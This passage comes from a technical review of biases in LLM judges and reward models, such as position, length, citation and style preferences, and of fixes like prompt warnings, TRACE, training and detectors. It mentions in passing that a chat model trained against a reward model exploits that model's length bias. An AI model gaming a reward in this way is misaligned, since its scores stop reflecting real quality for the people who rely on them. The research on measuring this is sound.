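Here r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, p̂ is the chance of winning that the current ratings predict, and K sets how far one result can move the rating. For each comparison, UDA uses a small trained neural network to choose K and replace r with a value between 0 and 1. The network takes as input how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same question, so it can learn to give less weight to a win for an answer that resembles the judge's. Its training target is the average of the ordinary ratings from all ten judges.

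On 100 new prompts with human preference labels, UDA raised the average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ones from 0.651 to 0.812. Judges' ratings of their own answers had ranged from 21% below to 56% above the other judges' average, and UDA narrowed that range to between 15% below and 4% above. Weak judges improved most. Zhang and colleagues warn that very good judges may lose some accuracy when UDA pulls their ratings towards those of the other judges.

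Averaging the ten judges' ordinary ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, higher than UDA's. Averaging is therefore the better choice for anyone who has all ten sets of ratings. UDA would be more useful to someone who trains the network once and then wants to rely on a single judge.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, the corrected judges agreed with one another even more closely, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, lower than before any correction.

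Zhang and colleagues give a theorem to support aligning judges, based on a simplified model in which each judge's error moves part of the way towards the average error:

$$\varepsilon_k' = \alpha\,\varepsilon_k + (1 - \alpha)\,\bar\varepsilon, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Alignment provably can't increase the total size of the errors. But averaging both sides over the judges gives ε̄′ = ε̄, so the average error stays the same. Suppose one of ten judges overrates its own model by 60 points and the other nine are accurate. If alignment is complete (α = 0), all ten judges overrate that model by 6 points. The total error is still 60 points, and the nine judges that were right about the model are now wrong.

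## What do instructions to ignore a feature achieve, and what do they cost?

Most users of an LLM judge can't train it to resist irrelevant features, as Zhou and colleagues did, but anyone can change its prompt. The most common remedy is therefore to tell the judge to ignore length, formatting or citations. Whether this works depends on the feature, and a strongly worded instruction can stop the judge from detecting real differences in quality.

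### Nine strategies for five judges

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge. None explicitly tells the judge to ignore style, although Soumik recommends doing so if the formatting can't be made uniform first. The baseline is a plain prompt. Two others change only the prompt, by adding a rubric with five criteria or asking for step-by-step reasoning. Another runs the judge with the answers in both orders and declares a tie if the verdicts differ. The rest take a majority vote over repeated runs, use judges from several model families, supply a reference answer, or combine some of these methods. The cheaper of the two combinations asks for rubric scores and reasoning in one prompt and runs it with the answers in both orders.

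The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict on 400 MT-Bench pairs, in percent.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Step by step | Cheaper combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
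| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |

With 20 comparisons against the baseline, about one would look significant by chance even if no strategy worked. Soumik therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons. The combination's gains for Claude (11.5 points) and Flash (7.5 points) clearly remain significant. Claude's 7.3-point gain from step-by-step reasoning is borderline. The abstract lists it as significant after correction but the discussion doesn't, probably because its p-value is 0.0009 in a regression and 0.004 in a simpler paired test, and the threshold lies between them. Flash's 4.7-point gain from judging both orders and Llama's 4.5-point gain from the combination are not significant after correction. Nothing significantly helped Gemini Pro or GPT-4o, but 400 pairs are too few to detect gains much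 below 4 or 5 points.

The biases did not fall to zero, and some grew. With the combination that gave Claude its gain of 11.5 points, its style bias rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its slight preference for short answers (−0.12) became a slight preference for long ones (+0.14). The same combination strengthened the preference for long answers in Llama (0.44 to 0.56) and Flash (0.24 to 0.36), and GPT-4o, which had almost no length preference before, developed one of 0.28. Step-by-step reasoning reduced style bias the most, but only from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro.

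Ties may explain part of the higher agreement. People declared a tie on 97 of the 400 pairs. Flash declared 17 ties with the plain prompt and 65 with the combination, while Claude's ties fell from 98 to 50. A judge can match people more often by choosing better which pairs to call ties, without becoming less biased.

The strong style bias that Soumik found (up to 0.76) seems to be a bias rather than a taste that people share. On 30 pairs with the same content, two human annotators chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. But the sample is tiny, one of the annotators was Soumik, and the two annotators agreed only 53% of the time.

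Soumik's much lower figure for position bias (at most 0.04) comes from pairs of *identical* answers, which are easy to recognise as ties. But on the MT-Bench pairs, judging each pair in both orders raised Llama's ties from 14 to 67, mostly because its verdicts changed with the order. On LLMBar, where one answer is always better, so a tie is always wrong, the same method lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% for GPT-4o and from 83.5% to 76.0% for Gemini Pro.

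### Naming the bias in the prompt

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, describing a specific bias to the judge and telling it to disregard the feature. Each test has 500 questions. For most biases, the judge must choose between a correct answer and a wrong one that has the tempting feature. For example, one question is what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens. The wrong answer is that the phone dies, and it cites an invented 2021 paper as evidence.

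The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the warning. For position bias, it instead gives the share of pairs on which the judge reached the same verdict in both orders.

| Feature | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 78.8 → 90.6 | 71.2 → 82.8 | 51.0 → 74.8 |
| Confident tone | 99.0 → 99.0 | 92.4 → 96.0 | 92.8 → 96.4 |
| Length | 94.0 → 95.2 | 95.0 → 94.4 | 76.4 → 75.4 |
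| Formatting | 97.6 → 96.8 | 95.2 → 94.6 | 91.2 → 90.8 |
| Position | 87.4 → 85.6 | 80.0 → 83.9 | 83.7 → 86.4 |

The warning helps a great deal with citations and hardly at all with length or formatting. Claude and gpt-oss had little room to improve on length and formatting, but Gemma got nearly a quarter of the length questions wrong and the warning did not help. The ordinary prompt for these questions already told the judge to avoid any potential bias, so the gains on citations come from naming and explaining the bias.

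For length bias, having the judge review its own verdict for signs of the bias and then decide again worked better, raising Gemma's accuracy from 76.4% to 91.6%. Across all judges and biases, the review improved 20 of 21 results, but it was less effective than the warning on citations. Of Claude's 106 citation errors, the warning corrected 62 and the review 28. In a typical failure, Claude flagged a citation as fraudulent but still rated its earlier verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

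In the citation test, the answer with citations is always the wrong one, so a judge that responded to the warning by distrusting citations would score as well as one that ignored them. The judge also can't declare a tie in these tests, and one answer is always simply wrong, so the results can't show whether the warning makes the judge miss subtler differences between answers.

An earlier test had mixed results. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gave five models a prompt warning against several biases at once. When a false statement said that most people favoured a wrong answer, the warning raised average accuracy by 19 points on a set of human preferences but lowered it by 2 points on chemistry questions. The warning also raised accuracy against false appeals to authority, by 2 points on the preference set and 14 points on the chemistry questions. The warning changed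 accuracy by no more than 2 points when the researchers moved the correct answer to the first or last position.

### Five prompts about citations

To find out what harm such instructions do, a researcher needs pairs where the judge should declare a tie and pairs where it shouldn't. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, included both in their benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, which concerns the citations, source titles and quoted passages that AI systems often show after searching for information.

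The first test uses 400 pairs of answers, half from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, and half from FinQA, whose questions are about company finances. Both answers in a pair have the same conclusion and evidence, but one adds a block of citations that repeats the evidence. On the HotpotQA pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the cited version 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties. When the added text had no citations, the three judges chose the shorter original in 92% to 99.8% of comparisons, so length does not explain their preference for the cited version.

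This preference could easily distort a leaderboard. In a small tournament judged by GPT-5.5, a system scored 66.6% without citations and 98.2% with them, though its answers were otherwise the same.

Zhao and colleagues then tried five prompts of increasing strictness:

1. Choose the better answer overall, or declare a tie.
2. Do the same, but don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited or sourced.
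3. Ignore citation formatting, source labels, length and polish unless they affect correctness or add necessary information.
4. Judge correctness first. If both answers are correct, let complete support or specific reasoning decide, but never presentation.
5. Prefer an answer only if it is more correct. If both reach the same correct conclusion, declare a tie, even if one has better support or reasoning.

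With strict prompting, every verdict on the content-equivalent pairs was a tie, so undeserved wins for the cited version fell to 0%. A prompt that demands ties should produce them, so the milder prompts are better evidence that instructions work. In 400 direct comparisons between the tournament system's cited and uncited answers, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer 371 times with prompt 1 and twice with prompt 4. Claude chose it 147 times with prompt 1 and never with prompt 4.

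Even prompt 2 had a large effect. Zhao and colleagues wrote 100 "soft" pairs in which the uncited answer is slightly more specific, though people mostly judged the pairs to be ties. With prompt 1, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer in 50.5% of these comparisons, DeepSeek in 24.5% and Claude in 10.0%. With prompt 2, none of the three models ever chose the cited answer.

### The loss of resolution

The drawback appears in another 100 HotpotQA pairs, where both answers reach the same correct conclusion but the cited one leaves out a step in the evidence. One question is where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers give Coahuila, Mexico, and include evidence about a group called the Mascogos, but only the uncited one connects the Mascogos to the Black Seminoles. Two annotators, who didn't know which answer was supposed to be better, both preferred the uncited one in 91 of the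 100 pairs.

The table shows the percentage of verdicts in which each judge chose the better answer. Almost all the other verdicts were ties, so the judges did not go back to favouring citations. The last column shows the result of removing the citations before judging.

| Judge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Citations removed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 2 | 99 |
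| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 97.5 | 91 | 71.5 | 11 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5 | 96.5 | 82.5 | 79 | 15 | 97 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.5 | 97.5 | 89.5 | 90 | 25.5 | 98.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100 | 99.5 | 97 | 43 | 52 | 96.5 |

The sharp drop at prompt 5 is the least informative result. That prompt requires a tie whenever both conclusions are correct, so GPT-5.5's 2% shows how well it follows instructions, and Gemma's 52% means it often failed to follow them. Zhao and colleagues call the prompt a stress test.

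Prompt 4 gives fairer evidence, because it tells the judge to prefer the answer with complete support when both answers are correct. Claude still missed the difference in 28.5% of comparisons and Gemma in 57%. Claude declared a tie on 42 of the pairs, but the human verdict was a tie on only about five of those, so close cases don't explain most of Claude's ties.

The size of the loss depends on the judge and the task. GPT-5.5 lost almost nothing before prompt 5. On 50 similar pairs from FinQA, where the worse answer skips a step in a calculation, Claude chose the better answer 94% of the time with prompt 4, but DeepSeek only 46%. Rewording prompts 3 and 4 without changing their meaning changed Claude's results by at most three points. A version that required a tie whenever the final answers matched produced only ties. The most important factor is therefore whether the prompt lets better reasoning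 break a tie.

An ordinary accuracy test would miss this problem, because the three commercial judges still chose the correct answer at least 93% of the time when the other was plainly wrong. Someone who checked only for citation bias and obvious errors would conclude that the stricter prompts had worked perfectly.

When a judge misses differences, comparing systems also takes more pairs. If ties fall on pairs at random, a judge that detects 71.5% of the differences needs 1.4 times as many pairs as one that detects them all to produce the same number of decisive verdicts, and a judge that detects 11% needs nine times as many.

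With prompt 1, every judge already chose the better answer in these pairs at least 99.5% of the time, despite the citations on the other one, so the instructions had nothing to fix. They made the judgments worse, as length regression sometimes does when the bias is doing no harm. Prompt 2 seems to be the best compromise, because it ended the undeserved wins on the soft pairs and lowered accuracy here by at most three points. However, Zhao and colleagues don't report its results on the content-equivalent pairs, where citations swayed the judges most.

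### A stable judge can be an insensitive one

The general point has a short proof. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, describe a judge J by two numbers:

$$S = P\big(J(x) = J(Tx)\big) \ \text{for edits } T \text{ that should not change the verdict},$$

$$R = P\big(J(x) \neq J(Tx)\big) \ \text{for edits } T \text{ that should}.$$

S measures *invariance*, how often a judge keeps its verdict after an irrelevant edit, and R measures *sensitivity*, how often it changes its verdict after a relevant one. The two kinds of edit don't overlap, so any combination of S and R is possible, and we can't infer R from a high S. For example, a judge that gives the same verdict to everything has perfect invariance and no sensitivity. Prompt 5 makes GPT-5.5 behave almost exactly like this on answers that share a correct conclusion.

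Chen and colleagues also measured both numbers for seven judges, using sentences about scientific findings. A relevant edit might change "may improve performance in this basin" to a claim about all basins, or remove the "may". Three annotators checked that such edits made the sentence claim more than its evidence supported. The judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed them after only 31.9% of relevant ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to relevant edits most often, changing its verdict after 56.1% of them.

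These figures partly depend on how Chen and colleagues turned the judges' scores into verdicts. They chose a cut-off that made each judge at least 90% invariant. With a looser cut-off, the judges would have caught more of the relevant edits but also reacted to more of the irrelevant ones. The experiment shows that current judges can pass a demanding test of invariance and still miss most of the changes that matter. It didn't compare prompts, so it can't show that instructions to ignore a feature lower R.

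### Removing the citations before judging

Zhao and colleagues remove the distracting feature instead of telling the judge to ignore it. Their method, TRACE, calls the model twice. The first call converts both answers into records with fixed fields for the conclusion, supporting facts, links in the reasoning, missing or weak support, unsupported claims and remaining doubts. The records leave out source titles, citation marks and formatting. In the second call, the model compares the two records without access to the original answers.

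This restored the judges' accuracy at finding the better answer to 96.5% to 100% (last column of the table above). On the FinQA pairs, the three commercial judges reached 98% to 100%. In GPT-5.5's tournament, the system's scores with and without citations became almost equal, at 83.2% and 83.0%. This works only if the records preserve the reasoning, since an earlier version that kept only what affected correctness could lose the differences in support.

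TRACE costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call, or about $19 to $22 per thousand comparisons with GPT-5.5. The first call may also do part of the judging. In these pairs, the worse answer is worse because it lacks a piece of evidence, and the record has a field for missing evidence. Once the first call has written "missing support" beside one answer, the second has little left to decide. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the high scores don't show how much each call contributes. Running the second call on records without that field would be a simple way to test this.

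A more limited form of normalisation avoids this problem but produces smaller gains. In *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) had four small reasoning models choose among solutions to competition mathematics problems. Before the choice, another model call rewrote each solution in plain prose, with instructions to preserve its length, reasoning, equations and final answer. The rewriting prompt didn't ask for an assessment of the solution.

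Across 12 combinations of judge and solutions, accuracy rose in eight, stayed the same in one and fell in three. The largest gain was 5.7 points, the largest loss was 2.8, and the average gain was about 1.4. A common style seems to help a little, though these figures include only cases where the judge's choice could be read in both conditions.

### Does this count as elimination?

Instructions don't eliminate a bias, even when a test finds no undeserved wins. The judge still processes the citations, and nothing in the model prevents them from affecting its verdict on another input. If a judge makes no such errors in 400 independent comparisons, its true error rate could still be almost 1%. Under strict prompting, GPT-5.5 also chose the cited answer in 0.1% of comparisons that used less artificial pairs.

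TRACE comes closer in principle. If the cited and uncited versions of an answer always produced identical records, the second call could not favour either version, and the citations would have no effect. But a language model writes the records after reading the citations, so the records can differ. When DeepSeek compared the tournament system's cited and uncited answers through TRACE, it chose the cited one 23 times in 400 and the uncited one five times. With prompt 1, which does nothing about the citations, it had chosen the cited one four times and the uncited one once, so for this judge the imbalance was larger when the citations were removed first.

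An ordinary program could do better than an instruction in a narrow set of cases. If every system puts its citations in a marked block at the end, the program can delete the block, so the judge receives the same text whether or not there were citations. This doesn't work for a source named in the middle of a sentence, where deleting the name may change the claim. It is also the wrong approach when judging a research assistant whose users want to check its sources, because good citations are part of what makes its answers good.

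Length is harder still, because even people disagree about which words are filler. Chen and colleagues planned to include padded sentences among their irrelevant edits, but dropped them because the annotators couldn't agree on whether the padding changed the claim. Some of it plainly did. Even "as is well known" asserts something new. After they filtered out such phrases, one annotator still thought that 32 of 46 additions made the sentence claim more, while the other two almost never thought so.

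## Can training teach a judge to ignore irrelevant features?

Unlike a warning in the prompt, training changes the model itself, usually by showing it many comparisons in which an irrelevant feature varies and rewarding it for choosing the better answer regardless of that feature. The methods tried so far reduce the biases they target, sometimes by more than half, but none has eliminated them. Some trained judges seem to have acquired the opposite bias.

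### Training on both orders

An early attempt dealt with position bias. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) collected 11 open models' answers to 105,000 questions, had GPT-4 score them in pairs, and trained smaller models to reproduce the scores. They also tried *swap augmentation*, which adds a copy of each training example with the two answers and their scores swapped.

In a test with a 7-billion-parameter judge and 3,500 examples, swap augmentation raised the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders from 73.5% to 78.9%. The judge still chose whichever answer came first on 15.3% of pairs, down from 19.8%. Part of the gain may come from the extra examples, since training on 10,000 ordinary examples gave 78.3%. The largest JudgeLM, with 33 billion parameters and the full training set, reached 91.4%, compared with 85.8% for GPT-4.

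Later work suggests that seeing both orders isn't enough, and that the reward matters more. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama judges on 22,000 pairs with a known better answer. For 17,000 real user prompts, the worse answer responded to a distorted version of the prompt. For 5,000 competition mathematics problems, it reached the wrong result. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the judge reasons its way to several verdicts on the same pair, and training makes the verdicts that earn more than the group's average more likely. Their consistency reward is

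$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdict is right in both orders,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A judge that always picks the first answer is right half the time, so an ordinary reward for correct verdicts gives it as much as random guessing, while the consistency reward gives it nothing.

The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter judge on a large set of answer pairs whose correctness is known. The last column covers the pairs left over from the other two columns, most of which the judge got wrong in both orders.

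| Training | Right in both orders | Verdict changes with the order | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 44.1% | 25.7% |
| One random order per pair | 38.3% | 36.7% | 25.0% |
| Both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% |
| Both orders, consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% |

Adding the second order to the training data made no difference here, though it did help on the much smaller JudgeBench. The consistency reward reduced order-dependent verdicts by about 8 points. Roughly 5 points' worth of those verdicts became correct in both orders and 3 became wrong in both, so the judge was hardly more accurate in either order alone.

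After training, the judge's verdict still depends on the order for 28.7% of pairs, so the judge is far from order-invariant. Someone who already runs the judge in both orders and counts a split verdict as a tie gets exact invariance without training, but training still helps by reducing the number of ties.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise judge on the same pairs, rewarding it when the better answer got the higher score. It scores each answer separately, so their order can't matter. It gave the better answer the higher score in 53.8% of pairs and tied the two answers in 9.4%. With half credit for ties, its accuracy is 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise judge's average of 58.3%. The pointwise judge decides more pairs than the pairwise judge, but gets a slightly larger share of its decisions wrong.

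### Training on altered answers

Zhou and colleagues, whose benchmark JudgeBiasBench tests 12 biases, also trained judges to resist those biases. They started from a large set of answer pairs with a known preference and had GPT-4o write worse answers. Each new answer was plausible but contained a subtle error and a feature that can bias judges, such as a confident tone or invented citations. For biases outside the answers, such as position, they altered the prompt instead. GPT-4o then checked that the original better answer was still better, and they discarded the 11.9% of examples that failed. Two people reviewed 100 of the remaining examples and found that the original better answer was still better in 96% of them and that 87% had the intended feature.

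The training differed for the two kinds of judge. Judges that write out a verdict first imitated GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples per bias and then went through GRPO, with a reward for the correct verdict. Judges that only output a score s minimized the loss

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(r^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(r^+)/\tau} + e^{s(r^-)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s(\tilde r_i)/\tau}},$$

where r⁺ is the better answer, r⁻ the original worse one, and each r̃ a worse answer with a tempting feature. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between scores. The loss is small only when the better answer scores well above all the others.

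| Judge | Training | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, written verdicts | None | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| | Without altered answers | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| | With altered answers | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, scores | Without altered answers | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
| | With altered answers | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scores | Without altered answers | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% |
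| | With altered answers | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% |

The bias sensitivity rate (BSR), the share of correct verdicts that an alteration overturns, fell by more than half in each case. But the judges don't seem to have learned to ignore the features. A judge that ignored them would be about equally accurate on altered and unaltered pairs, whereas the trained judges were 5 to 6.5 points more accurate on the altered ones. For the Qwen judge that writes out its verdicts, the alterations turned about 350 correct verdicts into wrong ones and about 590 wrong verdicts into correct ones.

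This looks like overcorrection. In the training data, the added worse answers have the confident tone or the citations, so a judge can earn its reward by treating those features as signs of a bad answer. The alterations may also have made some pairs easier, since Zhou and colleagues dropped pairs where Gemini preferred the altered worse answer. But untrained judges do worse on the altered pairs, so this can't be the main reason. Testing the judges on pairs where the *better* answer has one of these features would show whether they had learned to penalize it.

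Training on altered answers modestly reduced general ability. The Qwen judge that writes verdicts scored 3.7 points lower on JudgeBench, and about 1 to 2.5 points lower on three other benchmarks, than the same judge trained without altered answers. Adding more altered examples increased the losses without making the judge more robust. With equal numbers of altered and ordinary pairs, it lost 8.4 points on one benchmark, and its BSR was 11.9%.

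### A second model that looks for bias

Users can't retrain a closed judge such as Claude in this way. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, a 2025 conference paper, Yang, Bao and colleagues instead trained separate models, called detectors, to check the judge's verdicts. They built original and altered versions of the same questions to test for four biases, and labelled a verdict as biased if the judge was right on the original but wrong on the altered version. A reasoning model then wrote an analysis of each verdict. They kept about 1,670 analyses that reached the correct label and trained detectors of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce them.

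In use, the detector reads the question, the answers and the verdict. If it reports a bias, the judge reads the analysis and decides again. This repeats until the detector reports no bias or the process reaches a limit. The table gives averages over eight judges with the 8-billion-parameter detector.

| Test | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Length: correct verdicts | 54.4% | 91.6% |
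| False majority opinion: correct verdicts | 54.8% | 64.6% |
| Emotional tone: correct verdicts | 77.5% | 86.0% |
| Position: correct in both orders | 53.0% | 60.2% |

The large gain on length comes from an extreme test, in which the right answer is just a number and the wrong one includes about a paragraph of working. The position and majority tests treat human votes as correct, so some of the remaining errors may be disagreements with voters rather than bias.

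The detector also acts partly as a second judge. A biased verdict is wrong by definition, so when there are only two answers, reporting a bias amounts to recommending the other one. GPT-4o's accuracy on the length test rose from 71.6% to 76.4% when it received only the detector's label, and to 91.2% when it received the full analysis, which compares the answers. Much of the improvement may therefore come from help with the mathematics.

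Yang and colleagues ran the kind of reversed test that Zhou and colleagues' judges need, using a set in which the longer answer was always right. A detector trained on labels alone had done well on the ordinary test but got every length question in the reversed set wrong, so it had only learned to distrust long answers. The detector trained on the analyses stayed accurate.

The detector helped much less on other researchers' benchmarks. On LLMBar and JudgeBench, the 8-billion-parameter version raised average accuracy by only 1 to 2 points in tests of length and majority bias, compared with 37 and 10 points on the original tests. The largest version raised it by 5 to 11 points.

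### Reward models that don't track length

Length bias matters most in reward models, because a chat model trained to score highly will exploit it. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes a well-known remedy from 2024 called ODIN, which splits the reward into a part for quality and a part for length and discards the length part when training the chat model. Others remove the correlation after training. If φ is the length of an answer and g is its coefficient in a linear regression of the reward R on length and other features, the corrected reward is

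$$R'(x, y) = R(x, y) - g\,\phi(x, y).$$

As with the leaderboard corrections, repeating the regression on the same answers after the correction always gives a length coefficient of zero, but the coefficient may not be zero on other answers. Suppose a reward model's score rises by one point per 100 words up to 300 words and then stays flat. An analyst who fits the correction on answers shorter than 300 words will subtract one point per 100 words from answers of every length, so the corrected score will fall by one point for every 100 words beyond 300.

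Developers can also overcorrect when they choose training data that doesn't favour long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. For each question they had a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a correct answer that a model had made almost three times as long. A reward model should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often at either length. An older model did this much more often when the correct answer was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated their data against a preference for length, did it less often when the correct answer was long. The rewriting could have introduced mistakes into some of the long answers, which would justify part of this penalty.

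Fein and colleagues then removed the bias from the model's internal activations. They calculated the average difference between the activations for long and short correct answers, scaled it to a vector p of length 1, and subtracted that component from every activation h:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

This narrowed the gap in both the older and the newer models without significantly lowering accuracy on a general benchmark. Unlike a fixed penalty, it can correct a bias in either direction. It also reduced position bias and the bias against hedged answers, which had lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. It was less effective against sycophancy and a preference for the style of particular language models, probably because no single direction in the activations captures them.

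### When one bias replaces another

Even a length correction that works can have side effects when a chat model is trained against it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to score highly with a leading reward model, but subtracted a penalty for every 100 tokens in an answer. With a penalty of 4 or 8 points, the answers became shorter. The model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused these side effects.

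One likely reason is that features of writing are correlated. A short answer has less room for qualifications, so pressure to be brief also favours sounding certain, and nothing in the reward counteracted this.

The penalty was severe, though, and a milder one might have done less damage. On the unaltered pairs in JudgeBiasBench, the same reward model scores the better answer about 9 points higher than the worse one on average. With λ at 8, the penalty would cancel most of that difference if the better answer were 100 tokens longer. The reward model also belongs to one of the families that Fein and colleagues describe as already curated against wordiness, so it may not have needed a penalty.

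Researchers usually check such corrections by scoring the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues also prove, more generally, that no such score can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another feature or makes the chat model worse, even if the researcher knows the true quality of every answer. This is because training leads the chat model to write answers unlike those in the set, and the score doesn't measure how the reward model treats the new answers.

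They propose training or selecting answers with the corrected reward, then measuring what happened to length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias rather than replaced it. This problem is more serious for a public leaderboard, where developers can adapt their models to whatever the judge rewards, than for someone who only grades a fixed set of finished answers.

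### Does training on some biases protect against others?

None of these studies appears to train a judge on some biases and test it on others. Zhou and colleagues train and test on the same 12 biases. Yang and colleagues test their detector on new subjects and on two familiar biases at once, but not on a bias it wasn't trained on.

The closest evidence comes from a comparison that Zhou and colleagues made for another purpose. They trained Qwen scoring judges on different data with the same loss, which penalizes a judge only when the better answer fails to outscore the worse one by a set margin. Training on ordinary preferences gave a BSR of 33.3%. Adding OffsetBias, a dataset of worse answers that contain serious errors but look generally appealing, lowered it to 29.6%. Adding worse answers aimed at the 12 biases lowered it to 14.4%. Most of the reduction therefore came from training on the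 particular biases in the test. The two datasets may also differ in size and quality, which would explain some of the gap.

This would matter less if the list of biases were short. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, searched for new ones automatically. Their method starts with seven known biases and repeats four steps:

1. A large "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to include one of the known biases.
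2. The judge compares the answers. Where it chooses wrongly, it has to explain its choice and then defend the explanation.
3. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases behind them and merges duplicates.
4. The teacher adds each new bias to the worse answers in JudgeBench. If the judge's error rate rises at all, the bias joins the list.

After at most four rounds, the search had found between 14 biases (in Qwen3-8B) and 48 (in the smallest Qwen model tested). They included preferences for novel information and for answers that match a source's wording exactly. More data revealed more biases. In a single round with one judge, the search found 12 using a quarter of a large dataset and 27 using all of it.

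These counts are probably too high. Any rise in the error rate counts as a bias, and an alteration with no real effect would still raise it about half the time by chance. Many of the biases may also be length bias. On RewardBench, the alterations raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but cutting the altered answers back to about their original length lowered it to 27.9%. Lai and colleagues take the remaining 3 points as evidence that length isn't the main cause, although most of the rise had disappeared. But cutting an answer short can also make it visibly incomplete and easier to reject, so length probably explains less of the rise than this drop suggests, though more than Lai and colleagues conclude.

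The search still gives good reason to doubt any claim that a judge has no biases left. It can find only biases that the teacher can describe and that affect the data at hand, and it was still finding new ones when the data ran out. Some of these biases also affect other models. Ten biases first found in the smallest Qwen model were used to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, on which GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time. That figure is partly due to selection, since the benchmark keeps only pairs that another model had judged wrongly in both orders.

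Training on the biases that the search found lowered Mistral 7B's overall error rate on RewardBench from 14.3% to 13.3%, but its error rate on safety questions rose from 13.6% to 20.2%.

### Replacing the judge with programs

A more radical approach is to stop asking a language model for verdicts. In *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025) introduce PAJAMA, a system that uses 52 short Python programs written by GPT-4o, each of which scores one answer at a time. The programs check structure, relevance, readability, biased language, factual accuracy and safety. A statistical model estimates how reliable each program is and combines their votes. The programs cost about five cents to write, compared with $133 to $300 for labeling the same datasets with a language model.

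Each program scores an answer without seeing the other one, so position bias should be impossible. Yet the verdict stayed the same after a swap in only 85.9% of cases. The rule for turning two scores into a vote probably explains the rest:

$$\text{vote} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \text{score}(y_1) > \text{score}(y_2), \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When a program gives both answers the same score, its vote goes to the second one. A program that counts headings will often score two plain answers both zero. If tied programs abstained, the combined verdict should not depend at all on the order of the answers.

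The other biases are harder to fix. Verdicts stayed the same in 58.5% of cases when rich formatting was added, 57.8% when references were added and 55.6% in the gender bias test. Huang and colleagues report an average of 64.2% across all four tests, which is better than Qwen 2.5 14B's 48.4%, but two smaller language models did better than the programs on formatting.

The programs respond to formatting because GPT-4o wrote them to do so. The criterion for structure gives higher scores to answers with headings, emphasized text and words such as "therefore". The code then applies GPT-4o's preference for these features to every answer.

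Adding references seems to have had the opposite effect. The answer with added references won only 2.8% of the time, which Huang and colleagues attribute to programs that give no extra credit for citations. But if the programs ignored references, adding them wouldn't have changed so many verdicts. More likely, the added text lowered the score by changing other things the programs measure, such as sentence length or similarity to the question.

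People can read code, which gives it one advantage over a trained judge. If a line adds points for headings, they can delete it and check that no other line responds to headings. This doesn't work for the programs that call a language model trained to check facts or detect harmful content, since nobody can read those models line by line.

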